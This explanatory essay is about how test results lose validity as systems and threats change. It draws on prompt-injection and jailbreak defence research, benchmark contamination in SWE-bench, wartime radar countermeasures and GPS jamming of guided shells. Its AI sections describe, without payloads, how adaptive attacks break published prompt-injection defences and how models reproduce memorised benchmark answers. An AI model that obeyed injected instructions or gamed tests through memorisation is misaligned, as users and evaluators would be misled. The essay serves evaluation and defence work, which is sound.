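# How safety and capability evaluations lose validity as systems and attack methods change

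## What a test result claims and how it goes out of date

An evaluation is a test whose result people use to predict how a system, such as a radar set, a baggage scanner or a chatbot, will behave or perform in use. The test's validity is the degree to which its result supports the conclusion people draw from it, so one result can have high validity for a modest conclusion and low validity for an ambitious one. If a scanner catches nine in ten samples in a trial, that is good evidence about those samples on that day, but weaker evidence about the bombs smugglers will build in three years.

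ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires every test report to state that the results relate only to the items tested. One laboratory omitted the statement because its reports already gave the product's serial number. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting* answers that neither the serial number nor a customer's written consent justifies the omission, because readers must not extend the result to other items or take it for approval of a whole production lot.

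### Three things a result depends on

The test item is only one of the things that can differ between the test and the world. The notation P(S, A, C) covers all of them, where P is the performance of system version S against threat set A under conditions C.

S is the fixed version of the system that the testers examined. A is the threat set, which consists of the attacks, targets or countermeasures that the test included. C is everything else that could change the result, such as the weather, the operators' skill and the time allowed. For a language model, the main part of C is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) that testers use to bring out what the model can do.

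People tend to forget C, and it can matter more than anything else. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team then gave the same model better supporting tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. S and A were the same in both tests. It would have been badly wrong to read the 5% as a fact about the model rather than about the model with its original tools.

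A static test uses the same set of attacks or questions on every system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, usually by trying something, watching what happens and revising. Both are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Whether a test uses fixed or adaptive attacks changes the result a good deal. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. On one small model, the most successful attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the difference may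 come from the test cases, though, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, which cost far more to run, on 40 cases from a subset they describe as vulnerable.

### Three routes to staleness

Staleness is the validity a test result has lost since the test was run. It can happen because the threat changes, the system changes, or the test itself degrades with use.

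The threat changes when the attacks people face are no longer the ones in A. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years of release. Something similar can happen without an attacker through drift, which is change over time in the inputs a system meets or in what those inputs mean. A fraud detector is affected by drift when honest customers change their shopping habits, and also when a pattern that used to indicate an honest customer starts to indicate a thief.

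The system changes when its makers patch it, extend it or move it to new hardware. For example, a firm might certify a firewall in March and sell a rewritten version in June on the strength of the March result. Retraining a learned system, which means updating it on new data, also produces a new system that needs its own evaluation, even if the product keeps its name. AI agents, which keep memories and use outside tools, can also change without anyone releasing a new version. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes memories that fill with outdated assumptions and tool interfaces whose meaning shifts without notice. These changes don't show up as a failed test, because nobody reruns the release test on the changed agent.

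A test loses validity when its instruments degrade or its contents become known. A scanner whose sensors have drifted out of calibration gives different readings for the same sample, and AASHTO re:source's *Selecting Appropriate Calibration Intervals*, a guide for testing laboratories, lists this drift among the ordinary reasons to recalibrate. When a human panel or an AI model grades the answers, its standards can drift too, and a stricter judge makes an unchanged system look more dangerous. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) proposes keeping saved copies of the system and scoring the same copy with the old judge and the new one, so that any difference must come from the judge.

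Leaked test contents are harder to classify because the questions stay the same while the system, S, changes by having seen the answers. It still makes sense to count a leak as wear in the test, because the system may be no worse at the task than before, and a new set of questions would give a sound result.

Computer security certifiers have long had separate procedures for changes in the product and changes in the threat. The Common Criteria is an international scheme under which countries recognise one another's security certificates for computing products. Its rules, in CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), call testing a changed product "re-evaluation" and testing an unchanged product against newer attacks "re-assessment". Small changes can go through a simpler process called maintenance, in which the developer shows that the change did not undermine the original finding. Maintenance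 gives no assurance about attacks discovered since the certificate was issued.

The scheme's managers concluded that no validity period for a certificate could be right, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) states that a certificate is technically valid only at the moment of issue. Certificates last five years by default for administrative convenience, and users must judge for themselves whether the product still suits them. A vendor who wants longer can apply for re-assessment. At IPA, the Japanese certification body, a good result renews the certificate for another five years by default, and there is no limit on the number of applications.

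According to *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), evidence that would hold for years in traditional fields may become obsolete in months or even weeks for AI. This is a judgement, not based on a measured rate of decay, but the reasons are sensible: users adapt, competitors respond, and an agent's own actions change the setting it works in. The AI safety benchmark developers who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) named shifts in the inputs as a threat to their work, but they worried more immediately about leaks and about saturation, the point at which scores bunch so near the top that they no longer distinguish one system from another. Only one of them reported updating a benchmark regularly.

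### Tests that were wrong on the first day

Some tests were never as valid as people thought, which is different from a result going out of date. A result has gone out of date if a competent tester would have reached it on the day of the original test but would get a different one today. If a competent tester would have reached a different result even at the time of the original test, the test was misleading from the start.

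In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences for language models, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, though the majority had originally been reported to have rates near zero. They used established attack ideas, tuned patiently to each defence with a lot of computing, so a determined attacker could have done much the same in the week of publication. This suggests that the original results were too optimistic from the start, rather than made out of date by new attack methods.

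A benchmark can wear out and also have defects from the start. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Every leading model the company examined could reproduce, for certain tasks, the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text, so at least some of the answers had got into the training data. Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found that 59.4% of them had had serious defects since publication. Some of the automatic checks, for example, required a function name that the problem text never mentioned.

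Broken checks lower the score, while remembered answers raise it. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% is 82, or 16.4% of the whole set, so a model that failed those and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently by using what it remembered. A reader of the headline score could not have known how much of it came from skill, how much came from memory, or how much skill the broken checks had hidden.

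The remedy depends on what went wrong. New questions can replace ones that have leaked, and a measuring instrument that has drifted can be recalibrated, but rerunning a defective test repeats the defect. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of the old one. Within months it had audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrawn the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

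### A worked example: 90% on paper

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the known kinds of threat and 30% of a new kind. Its certificate dates from a time when the new kind did not exist, so the certified figure is 90%. Let q be the share of threats that are of the new kind. The true detection rate is then

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.9 − 0.6q

and it falls by six percentage points for every ten that the new kind gains.

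| New kind as a share of all threats | Certified rate | True detection rate | Threats missed per 100 | New kind as a share of threats caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 10 | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 84% | 16 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 78% | 22 | 7.7% |
| 30% | 90% | 72% | 28 | 12.5% |
| 40% | 90% | 66% | 34 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 40 | 25% |

The number of missed threats quadruples across the table, while the detection rate drops by only a third. Most users care about the missed threats.

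The detector has not changed, so anyone who repeats the original test will get 90% again. The last column shows why the operator may not notice the drop either. The detector misses most threats of the new kind, so they are under-represented among its catches. When one threat in ten is new, fewer than one catch in 25 is, and an operator who studies only the catches will think the problem is small. Even a proper field trial could miss the change at this stage. A tester who gathered 100 current threats would expect the detector to catch about 84, but chance alone shifts such a count by three or four in either direction, so the tester might attribute the drop from 90 to chance.

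In the example, q grows without a stated cause. When attackers can adapt, q grows because they have a strong reason to switch once they learn that the new kind of attack gets through seven times as often as the old (70% against 10%).

### The four-cell comparison

When developers learn that a test result is out of date, they usually upgrade or retrain the system and then want to show that the upgrade worked. Running the old test's attacks on the new system and comparing the results can be badly misleading, though it is the natural way to do this. Testing each system against attacks adapted to it as well shows the problem, and gives four measurements in all. The figures here are invented attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

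| | Old attacks | Attacks adapted to the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 60% | 75% |
| **New system** | 10% | 70% |

The upgrade produces a fall of 50 percentage points in the left-hand column but only five in the right-hand column. Both measurements are correct, but only the right-hand column shows what happens after attackers have had time to study the new system. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example from Google DeepMind's Gemini models. The success rate of old attacks fell from 92% to 18% on the new model, while a new search for attacks reached 94.6% in one scenario.

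Part of the apparent gain comes from how the attacks were selected. Suppose two systems are equally weak, but in different places. An attacker searches for attacks that beat the old system and keeps the ones that work. Most of these fail on the new system because they were chosen to exploit the old system's weak spots, so the new system seems stronger. If the attacks had been collected against the new system, the old one would seem stronger. Retraining inflates the apparent gain further when the new training data includes the old attacks, because the system is then tested on examples it has already seen.

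The cell for the new system and old attacks is still useful because it shows whether attacks already in circulation will keep working. Many attackers copy published attacks and never adapt them. The fall from 60% to 10% is real protection against those attackers until somebody publishes a new attack.

To fill in the right-hand column fairly, evaluators should give the search for adapted attacks the same time and computing budget against both systems, because a less thorough search against the new one would make it look stronger than it is. Even then, a failed search is weak evidence of strength. Shi and colleagues found that adapted attacks sometimes did worse than recycled ones, and suspect that some defences give the search feedback too poor to guide it, while leaving the underlying system as weak as before. It is therefore sensible to run both kinds of attack and report whichever succeeds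 more often. The same judge should score all four cells. The makers must also have kept a working snapshot of the old system. Without one, nobody can run new attacks on it, and the only figures available are those recorded at the time.

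## Airborne radar against U-boats, 1942 to 1943

During the Second World War, German submarines (U-boats) sailed from ports in occupied France to attack the convoys that supplied Britain. To reach the open Atlantic they had to cross the Bay of Biscay, within range of aircraft based in Britain. A U-boat ran on batteries when submerged and had to surface to recharge them, so it could not make the whole crossing underwater. From September 1941 British aircraft patrolled the Bay to catch boats on the surface.

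By December the boats were surfacing only at night. British ASV ("anti-surface vessel") radar could find them in the dark but lost them over the last mile of the approach, because the set could not switch from sending to receiving fast enough to catch an echo from so close. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh solved this, at first without official backing, by mounting a powerful searchlight under the aircraft. Bombers with Leigh's light and the ASV Mark II radar, which had a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, began night patrols in June 1942, according to *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990), a reanalysis of the campaign.

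Airborne radar worked against U-boats for about four months. In *Offensive Search*, a chapter of their report on the antisubmarine war, the American analysts Charles Sternhell and Alan Thorndike calculate that sightings equaled 43% of the number of U-boat crossings from June to September 1942, but only 13% from October to January. By then the Germans had begun to equip the boats with Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar's transmissions and gave the crew time to dive.

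### Why the boat can hear the radar first

A radar sends out a radio pulse and detects the part that the target reflects. The pulse spreads as it travels, so its strength at distance R is proportional to 1/R². The reflection spreads again on the way back, so the strength of the echo that reaches the aircraft is proportional to 1/R⁴. A receiver on the boat picks up the pulse after only the outward journey, when its strength is still proportional to 1/R².

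At distance R, the radar pulse reaching the boat is stronger than the echo returning to the aircraft by a factor of 4πR²/σ, where σ is the boat's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how much energy it reflects. For an illustrative σ of 100 square metres and a distance of 10 kilometres, the factor is about 12.6 million. Extra power gives the boat a larger advantage, because sixteen times the power doubles the distance at which the radar can detect the boat but quadruples the distance at which the boat can detect the radar.

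The radar has some offsetting advantages. Its designer knows the exact wavelength of the echo and the direction it will come from, and can filter out most other radio noise. The boat's receiver has to cover all directions and a range of wavelengths, and it detects nothing outside that range.

Metox was a French receiver that the Germans hurriedly adapted. U-boats began using it in September 1942, and some still lacked it at the end of the year. Sources disagree about its range. McCue writes that it could detect the Mark II radar from much farther away than the radar could detect a submarine. *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking unit, puts its effective range at probably six miles, less than the ten miles McCue gives as the radar's best range against a submarine. A boat with six miles' warning could still escape,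 because the aircraft had to get close enough to see it before attacking.

### The operational sweep rate

A fall in sightings did not prove that Metox was working, since sightings also fall when fewer boats cross or fewer aircraft fly. Operational researchers, the scientists who studied military operations from their records, removed both effects with a measure called the operational sweep rate:

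Q = C × A / (N × T)

Here C is the number of contacts in a period, A the area of sea, N the average number of U-boats in it and T the flying hours. (These are not the A and C of the previous section.) N/A is the density of U-boats, so Q is the area that a searcher who found every boat in the water covered would have to search each hour to make the same number of contacts.

Aircraft flew 4,100 hours in September 1942 and the same number in October, so the two months are easy to compare. The searchable part of the Bay covered 130,000 square miles. In September the aircraft made 39 sightings, and Allied intelligence estimated that an average of six boats were present. In October they made 18 sightings, with an estimated average of seven boats present.

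September: Q = 39 × 130,000 / (6 × 4,100) = 206 square miles per hour

October: Q = 18 × 130,000 / (7 × 4,100) = 82 square miles per hour

At September's rate, October's patrols would have made about 45 sightings, but they made 18. Chance typically shifts a count of 45 by about seven either way, or by more if sightings come in clusters, so the shortfall is hard to put down to bad luck.

The weak point in the calculation is N, which the analysts had to estimate. McCue recalculated it from the war diary of Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, and got 5.80 boats for September and 9.39 for October. With those figures Q falls from 213 to 61, so the real drop was larger than the wartime analysts thought.

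T is also open to question as a measure of effort. C.H. Waddington, who worked in the British antisubmarine research section, argued that miles flown were a better measure than hours. A faster aircraft covers more sea in an hour, so switching to faster aircraft could raise Q even if the radar did not improve.

### Was Metox really the cause?

Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted U-boats, had already tested whether the boats could detect its radar. In August 1941, aircraft without radar seemed to be finding more U-boats than aircraft with it, which raised the fear that radar was warning the boats. The following month, aircraft flying off the French port of Brest switched their radar off in alternate weeks, so that the weather and the number of boats would be roughly the same for both groups. They made three contacts in 528 hours with radar off and eight in 541 hours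 with it on. If radar made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about one time in eight. The result is weak evidence that radar helped, and it gave no support to the fear that radar was warning the boats. Later intelligence confirmed that the Germans were not yet listening for it.

Nobody ran such a test in the autumn of 1942, so analysts had to rule out other causes afterwards. The most obvious was day length, because British equipment tended to arrive in spring, as the days lengthened, and German countermeasures in autumn, as they shortened. McCue fitted the monthly sweep rate to the hours of daylight and found that each extra hour added about 16 square miles per hour. October days in the Bay are roughly an hour and a half shorter than September days, which would explain a fall of about 25 square miles per hour, but the actual fall was about 150. Daylight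 accounted for only 14% of the variation over the two years. After McCue removed its effect, the rate still rose after British innovations and fell after German ones.

In *Offensive Search*, Sternhell and Thorndike call the Metox receivers undoubtedly the chief reason for the drop in the rate. They are much less sure in the next chapter of the same report, *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, where they compare the Bay with the sea around Trinidad. Around Trinidad, from August 1942 to January 1943, aircraft using radar had a sweep rate of 241 and aircraft without it 127. Radar should not have kept such an advantage if U-boats had been detecting it. The advantage had gone by December and January, which weakens this inference, but those two months include only four radar contacts.

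One tentative explanation is that Metox's effect on the crews was mainly psychological. The Leigh Light had frightened them into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and they went back to surfacing at night once they had a receiver they trusted. If so, Metox did cause the drop in sightings, but it need not have been a good receiver. The analysts could tell from the sweep rate that something had changed and by how much, but they needed comparisons like the one with Trinidad to identify the cause.

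Secrecy may also have misled the analysts. In January 1942, aircraft made five sightings in 350 hours, an unusually high rate. McCue suspects that codebreakers were reading the U-boats' messages and steering patrols towards them, and that the analysts were given an inflated count of boats to conceal this. The official estimate was nine boats, while Dönitz's diary implies about four. McCue's explanation is a guess, but it fits the figures.

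### Centimetre radar

The British countered Metox with the ASV Mark III, a 10-centimetre radar that came into use over the Bay early in 1943. Sternhell and Thorndike put the shortest wavelength Metox could receive at 130 centimetres, and OP-20-G puts it at 60, but by either figure Metox could not detect the new radar. The table pools McCue's monthly figures into four periods and gives Q in square miles per hour, calculated first from wartime estimates of the number of boats present and then from the numbers in Dönitz's diary.

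| Period | Main change | Flying hours | Sightings | Q, wartime estimate | Q, Dönitz's diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun–Sep 1942 | Metre-wave radar and searchlight at night | 13,650 | 122 | 244 | 228 |
| Oct 1942–Jan 1943 | Spread of Metox | 15,230 | 61 | 67 | 60 |
| Feb–Jul 1943 | Centimetre-wave radar | 33,150 | 365 | 234 | 142 |
| Aug–Dec 1943 | Boats submerge as much as possible | 34,000 | 62 | 80 | 28 |

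With the new radar, the sweep rate was 3.5 times that of the previous winter by the wartime estimates and 2.4 times by the German records. By the wartime estimates, it had fully recovered to its level of the previous summer, before Metox, but by the German records it had reached only about 60% of that level. The figures differ because boats were spending more of the crossing underwater, where they moved slowly, so more of them were in the Bay at any time than the Allies supposed.

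Neither comparison isolates the radar's effect. Many aircraft still carried the old set, which lowers the average. Dönitz also changed tactics in April 1943, ordering boats to cross on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their guns, which must have made them easier to see with or without radar.

### What the Germans thought was happening

The first sign on the German side was that boats came under attack when their receivers had given no warning. Hartenstein of U-156 correctly identified the cause in a message of 7 March 1943, which OP-20-G later quoted: "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless." In May, another commander reported that aircraft "without radar" had flown at his boat twice in the dark.

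Headquarters spent months on other theories. One was that Metox was receiving signals too high-pitched to hear, so technicians added a visual indicator. Some Allied aircraft in the Mediterranean happened to be using such signals. The indicator detected them, which seems to have persuaded the Germans for a couple of months that they had solved the problem. Another theory was that the Allies were detecting the boats' heat, so the Germans covered boats with special paint, which according to McCue made them more visible to radar.

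The most damaging theory was that Metox itself was giving boats away. The receiver emitted radio waves, and German experiments showed that another receiver could detect them from 30 miles away. A British prisoner falsely claimed that aircraft were homing in on these emissions. The Allies had considered doing so but rejected the idea as impractical. The experiments were sound evidence that Metox could give a boat away, but they did little to show that this was happening.

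B.d.U. (1943), the war log of Dönitz's headquarters, records the loss of 34 boats in July, 13 of them in the Bay. The entry attributes the losses to Allied air superiority and probably the inferior receivers, and also mentions the danger from Metox's radiation and a suspicion of sabotage. On 13 August a radio order, preserved in *Enclosure to the Kriegstagebuch of "U-230"*, banned Metox in all sea areas.

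In March the German air force recovered a 10-centimetre radar from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam, but the U-boat command did not realise until September that such radar explained its losses. Sternhell and Thorndike call the delay unexplained. McCue offers a partial explanation. In May the Germans tried Naxos, a receiver for the right wavelengths, but it was so insensitive that it detected nothing, and they took this as evidence that no such radar was in use. On this account, the test was misleading from the start. However, Sternhell and Thorndike date the first Naxos sets to the autumn, which would rule out McCue's explanation.

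Dönitz had the records to use his own loss rate as a simple alarm. By McCue's count, one of 117 crossings ended in a sinking in April, and 13 of 77 in July. The rising loss rate alone would not have identified the cause, but combined with the receivers' silence during attacks, it would have pointed to a detector whose signals the receivers could not pick up. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), an official British history, states that the German armed forces had no equivalent of operational research.

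### When the alarm sounds too loudly

The sweep rate collapsed again in August 1943, but this time a receiver had little to do with it. Dönitz had told boats to stay submerged as much as possible, and they moved slowly along the Spanish coast, out of reach of aircraft from Britain. Measured by Q, a boat that hides all day is a failure of search. But slow underwater crossings left boats less time to attack ships, and McCue concludes that much of the patrols' benefit came from this.

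The Allies then made the opposite mistake. When intelligence about Naxos reached them in December 1943, several squadrons turned their radar off completely, and others tried to disguise it. One device, Vixen, gradually reduced the radar's power as the aircraft approached. This is sound in principle because, if power falls with the cube of the range, the echo still strengthens as the aircraft closes in, while the signal at the boat fades as though the aircraft were leaving. But Vixen needed a first contact at 15 miles or more, which crews seldom got, and its value was never established in operations.

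Sternhell and Thorndike estimated how many U-boat sightings Naxos could have prevented. Judging by earlier months, night patrols over the Bay from October 1943 to January 1944 should have made 149 contacts. They made 46 sightings, and another 65 radar contacts, probably U-boats, disappeared before anyone saw them. If Naxos caused the whole shortfall, it prevented 69% of expected sightings. Some of the shortfall probably came from inexperience, since one group of aircraft made only one sighting when analysts expected 25. Without that group, the reduction is 64%. Sternhell and Thorndike thought the average loss across day and night and other areas was perhaps 25 to 50%.

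They advised keeping the radar on. Even with Naxos in use, radar found more boats than crews could by eye, especially at night, so the squadrons that switched it off missed boats they could have found.

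## GPS-guided Excalibur shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a set of map coordinates using GPS, the US satellite navigation system. Ukrainian gunners began firing it at Russian forces in 2022. According to a confidential Ukrainian report, only 6% were hitting their targets by August 2023. As with British radar in the Bay of Biscay, the equipment had stayed the same while the enemy learned to interfere with it. The evidence for Excalibur is much thinner, because only a few slightly inconsistent percentages are public, whereas McCue could recalculate the radar's sweep rate from monthly wartime records.

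### How the shell finds its way

The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing. In flight, an inertial measurement unit senses the shell's accelerations and rotations, and a computer adds them up to calculate its position. This method needs no outside signal, but small errors accumulate, so a GPS receiver supplies position fixes to correct them.

If the receiver loses the satellites, the errors grow quickly. Suppose an accelerometer has a constant bias b, meaning that it always reads slightly too high. After t seconds the computer's estimate of speed is wrong by bt and its estimate of position by ½bt². For an illustrative bias of 10 milli-g (a hundredth of the acceleration due to gravity, or 0.098 m/s²):

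After 20 seconds: ½ × 0.098 × 20² ≈ 20 metres

After 60 seconds: ½ × 0.098 × 60² ≈ 176 metres

The US Army requires the Ib version of Excalibur to be accurate to 10 metres. With this bias, the shell's error would exceed 10 metres after 14 seconds without GPS. The error would stay within 10 metres for a minute only if the bias were below about 0.6 milli-g.

The shell's position error builds up from its last good GPS fix, so a jammer's range matters a great deal. A weak jammer beside the target might block GPS for only the last 10 seconds of flight, which would add about 5 metres of error.

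Jamming means transmitting noise that drowns out the satellites' signals. *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, shows how easy this is. The satellites are about 20,200 kilometres away, and their signals are extremely weak on arrival. The Russian R-330Zh jammer transmits with 10 kilowatts, and by RUSI's rough calculation its signal 30 kilometres away is still about 71 decibels, or more than ten million times, stronger than the satellites' signals.

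Spoofing means transmitting false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. A jammed shell falls back on its inertial unit and drifts, but a spoofed shell can steer precisely to the wrong place and miss by far more. Encryption is a good defence against simple spoofing, because a receiver that accepts only the encrypted military signal ignores imitations. It helps less against jamming, since enough noise will hide the encrypted signal too. RUSI's commentary also raises the possibility of capturing the encrypted signal and rebroadcasting it, slightly altered, at higher power.

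### How far the hit rate fell

Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute think tank, told a committee of the US Congress that Excalibur had a "70% efficiency rate hitting targets" when Ukraine first used it and 6% after six weeks (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). He credits the example to Jack Watling of RUSI and gives no data. His testimony is inconsistent on the timing, since Defense One (2024) quotes the spoken version as saying the fall took "a matter of a few months".

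Ukrainian assessments describe a slower decline. The Washington Post obtained one in which the hit rate fell from above 50% in early 2023 to below 10% several months later. The New York Times also saw a Ukrainian report on the shell. According to Kyiv Post's summary of that report, Ukraine fired nearly 3,000 shells between December 2022 and August 2023, and the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. The Washington Post and The New York Times were probably describing the same research, so their accounts do not independently confirm each other.

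The rate could not have dropped to 6% within six weeks of the shell's first use in 2022 and been 55% across the front in January 2023, unless Patt's figures come from one sector. Jammers are local, and one Ukrainian artillery commander in the Donetsk region said their unit gave up on Excalibur in early 2023, when the overall rate was near its peak.

Outsiders cannot fully check the Ukrainian figures. Kyiv Post points out that nobody has said how close a shell had to land to count as a hit, and a 10-metre miss matters much more against a dug-in gun than against a parked truck. The counts came from direct visual observation, but according to the assessment, crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and many landed unobserved, so the final rate is uncertain.

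Suppose crews fired 50 shells in August and observers confirmed three hits. The measured hit rate would be 6%, but with so few shells the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. If observers had watched only 20 of the 50 shells, the same three hits would give a measured rate of 15%.

Still, poor observation alone cannot explain the fall from 55% to 6%. Even if observers saw every hit in January, they would have had to miss about nine in ten in August.

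The report's cost figures suggest that the starting hit rate of 55% may be too high. The cost per successful strike rose about sixfold, from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August, while the hit rate fell ninefold. If the price per shell stayed constant, both should have changed by the same factor. In the worst case only one shell in 19 hit, which fits $1.9 million if a shell costs about $100,000. At that price, $300,000 per hit implies that one shell in three hit in January. Perhaps 55% was a brief peak, or the two calculations counted different shells.

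The assessment blamed GPS jamming, which is very likely the main cause. But the Washington Post also reported that guided shells from other Western countries became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody has explained why. Crews may also have entered wrong coordinates, especially for the target's height, or skipped some of the time-consuming calculations that Excalibur needs, but it seems unlikely that either problem became nine times worse in eight months. Firing at similar targets with and without jammers nearby would separate the causes. Coastal Command made a similar comparison by switching its radar off in alternate weeks, but there is no public record of one for Excalibur.

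### Bombs and rockets that use the same signal

The records of other American weapons in Ukraine that depend on GPS help to show what jamming can and cannot explain. JDAM is a kit that turns an ordinary aircraft bomb into a guided one. According to US Air Force figures quoted by Kyiv Post, half of the bombs should land within 5 metres of the target with GPS. Without it, half should land within 30 metres on flights of up to 100 seconds, if the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate starting position.

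Ukraine first used JDAMs in February 2023, and within weeks they were missing by anything from 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. Loss of GPS would explain the smaller misses but not the largest. Drift from a constant bias grows with the square of time, so a bomb that drifts 30 metres in 100 seconds would need more than ten minutes to drift 1.2 kilometres, longer than it stays in the air. Spoofing could cause a miss that large, and so could a bad starting position from Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft.

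The Americans supplied an improved JDAM guidance system in May 2023. Russian forces then stepped up their countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it was above 60% for much of the year. These figures cannot show how much the upgrade helped, because the old version was never used against the July jamming, nor the new one against February's. The upgrade may have been very effective even though the hit rate fell after it.

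The Ukrainian assessments did not cover GMLRS, the guided rockets that HIMARS launchers fire, and the evidence on them is mostly anecdotal. One senior Ukrainian official said that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the war's second year. However, the Washington Post reports that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. That is enough to put a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge into the water.

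The GBU-39, a small glide bomb, hit its target nearly 90% of the time when Ukrainian aircraft dropped it. A version launched from the ground on a rocket, called GLSDB, did so badly that the Americans took it back for adjustment. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, said that an unnamed weapon, which experts took to be GLSDB, had failed for several reasons, including jamming. A result for the air-dropped version is therefore weak evidence of how the ground-launched one will perform. Ukraine had received the GBU-39 only in November 2023, so the 90% figure covers a few months at most. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

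### What the tests before the war covered

Testers had fired Excalibur under GPS jamming long before the war. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, in which soldiers use a weapon under realistic conditions, reported on those firings. The Army sent the first version, Ia-1, to Iraq in 2007 before its operational tests were complete. DOT&E's *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectile* acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly evaluated the effect of GPS jamming and said that trials of the next version, Ia-2, would address it.

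Those trials included plenty of jamming. In 2009 the Army fired 28 Ia-2 shells in one series of tests, 26 of them under jamming, with an average miss of less than 10 metres, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*. The next year's report, DOT&E's *Excalibur*, concluded that Ia-2 could meet its requirements against "countermeasured targets" if the crew had an accurate target location. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reports that in a 2014 test the Ib version achieved the required accuracy with or without jamming and had a median miss of 2 metres.

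None of these reports states the number of jammers, their power, their distance from the target, or whether the tests included spoofing. A jammer that blocks GPS for the last 10 seconds of flight and one that blocks it for the last minute would both be recorded as "GPS jamming present", though the resulting drift would be 36 times larger in the second case. The tests may therefore have included jamming at the wrong strength.

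The 2014 result went out of date if Russia developed stronger jammers or better techniques in 2023. If Russia already had adequate jammers in 2014 and only needed to move them into position, the result was misleading from the start, because a tester who had copied those jammers would have seen the shell fail. The shell's early success in Ukraine is consistent with both explanations, so it is hard to say which is right. Neither the Washington Post nor Kyiv Post identifies which version Ukraine fired. If some were Ia-1 shells, the tests of Ia-2 and Ib did not apply to them.

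Excalibur's record in earlier wars did not predict how it would perform in Ukraine. By October 2010 American units had fired about 200 of the shells in Iraq and Afghanistan with 87% reliability, but their opponents there had no jammers comparable to Russia's.

### New antennas, receivers and seekers

The quickest response was to attack the jammers, which are fairly easy to find because their signals have to be strong. Ukrainian forces sometimes destroyed them with drones before firing HIMARS rockets. Kyiv Post reported in 2024 that the United States also planned to supply JDAMs with seekers that home on the source of the jamming. If the Russians increase a jammer's power, it protects a larger area but becomes easier to hit.

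Replacing the receivers takes longer. *U.S. Army partnerships bring critical Assured PNT capabilities to American soldiers* (Wilson, 2025) describes work to improve Excalibur and a cheaper guidance kit that screws onto ordinary shells. One version of the kit, released in 2025, uses M-code, the newer encrypted military GPS signal. The Army planned to issue another, with added protection against jamming, in 2026. It also had more than 300,000 older GPS receivers to update or replace.

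Other designs depend less on GPS. Excalibur HTK has a seeker that looks for the target, and RTX, its maker, says it completed a test of the seeker's design in December 2025. In 2026 the Army gave General Atomics a contract for a long-range shell meant to stay precise when GPS is unavailable, but Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round* puts its entry into service as late as fiscal 2030. Hit rates for the improved Excalibur against Russian jamming are not public.

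The best recent evidence that new antennas work comes from Russia's glide bombs, which use satellite navigation that Ukraine jams. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* (2026) describes how journalists at Texty.org.ua used satellite images to count bomb strikes on the strips of woodland where Ukrainian troops shelter, then compared the count with what random bombing would produce. Near Selidovo in 2025, the bombs hit woodland only 1.3 times as often as random bombing would. Near Malaya Tokmachka in 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to about 3.5.

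The researchers attribute much of the improvement to antennas made of several elements. A jamming signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, so the receiver can combine the elements' outputs to cancel signals from the jammer's direction. An antenna with N elements can cancel about N − 1 directions. Russian bombs went from four elements to 16, and some carry two 16-element antennas. Ukraine would need to jam those from at least 32 directions at once, which is impractical along a whole front.

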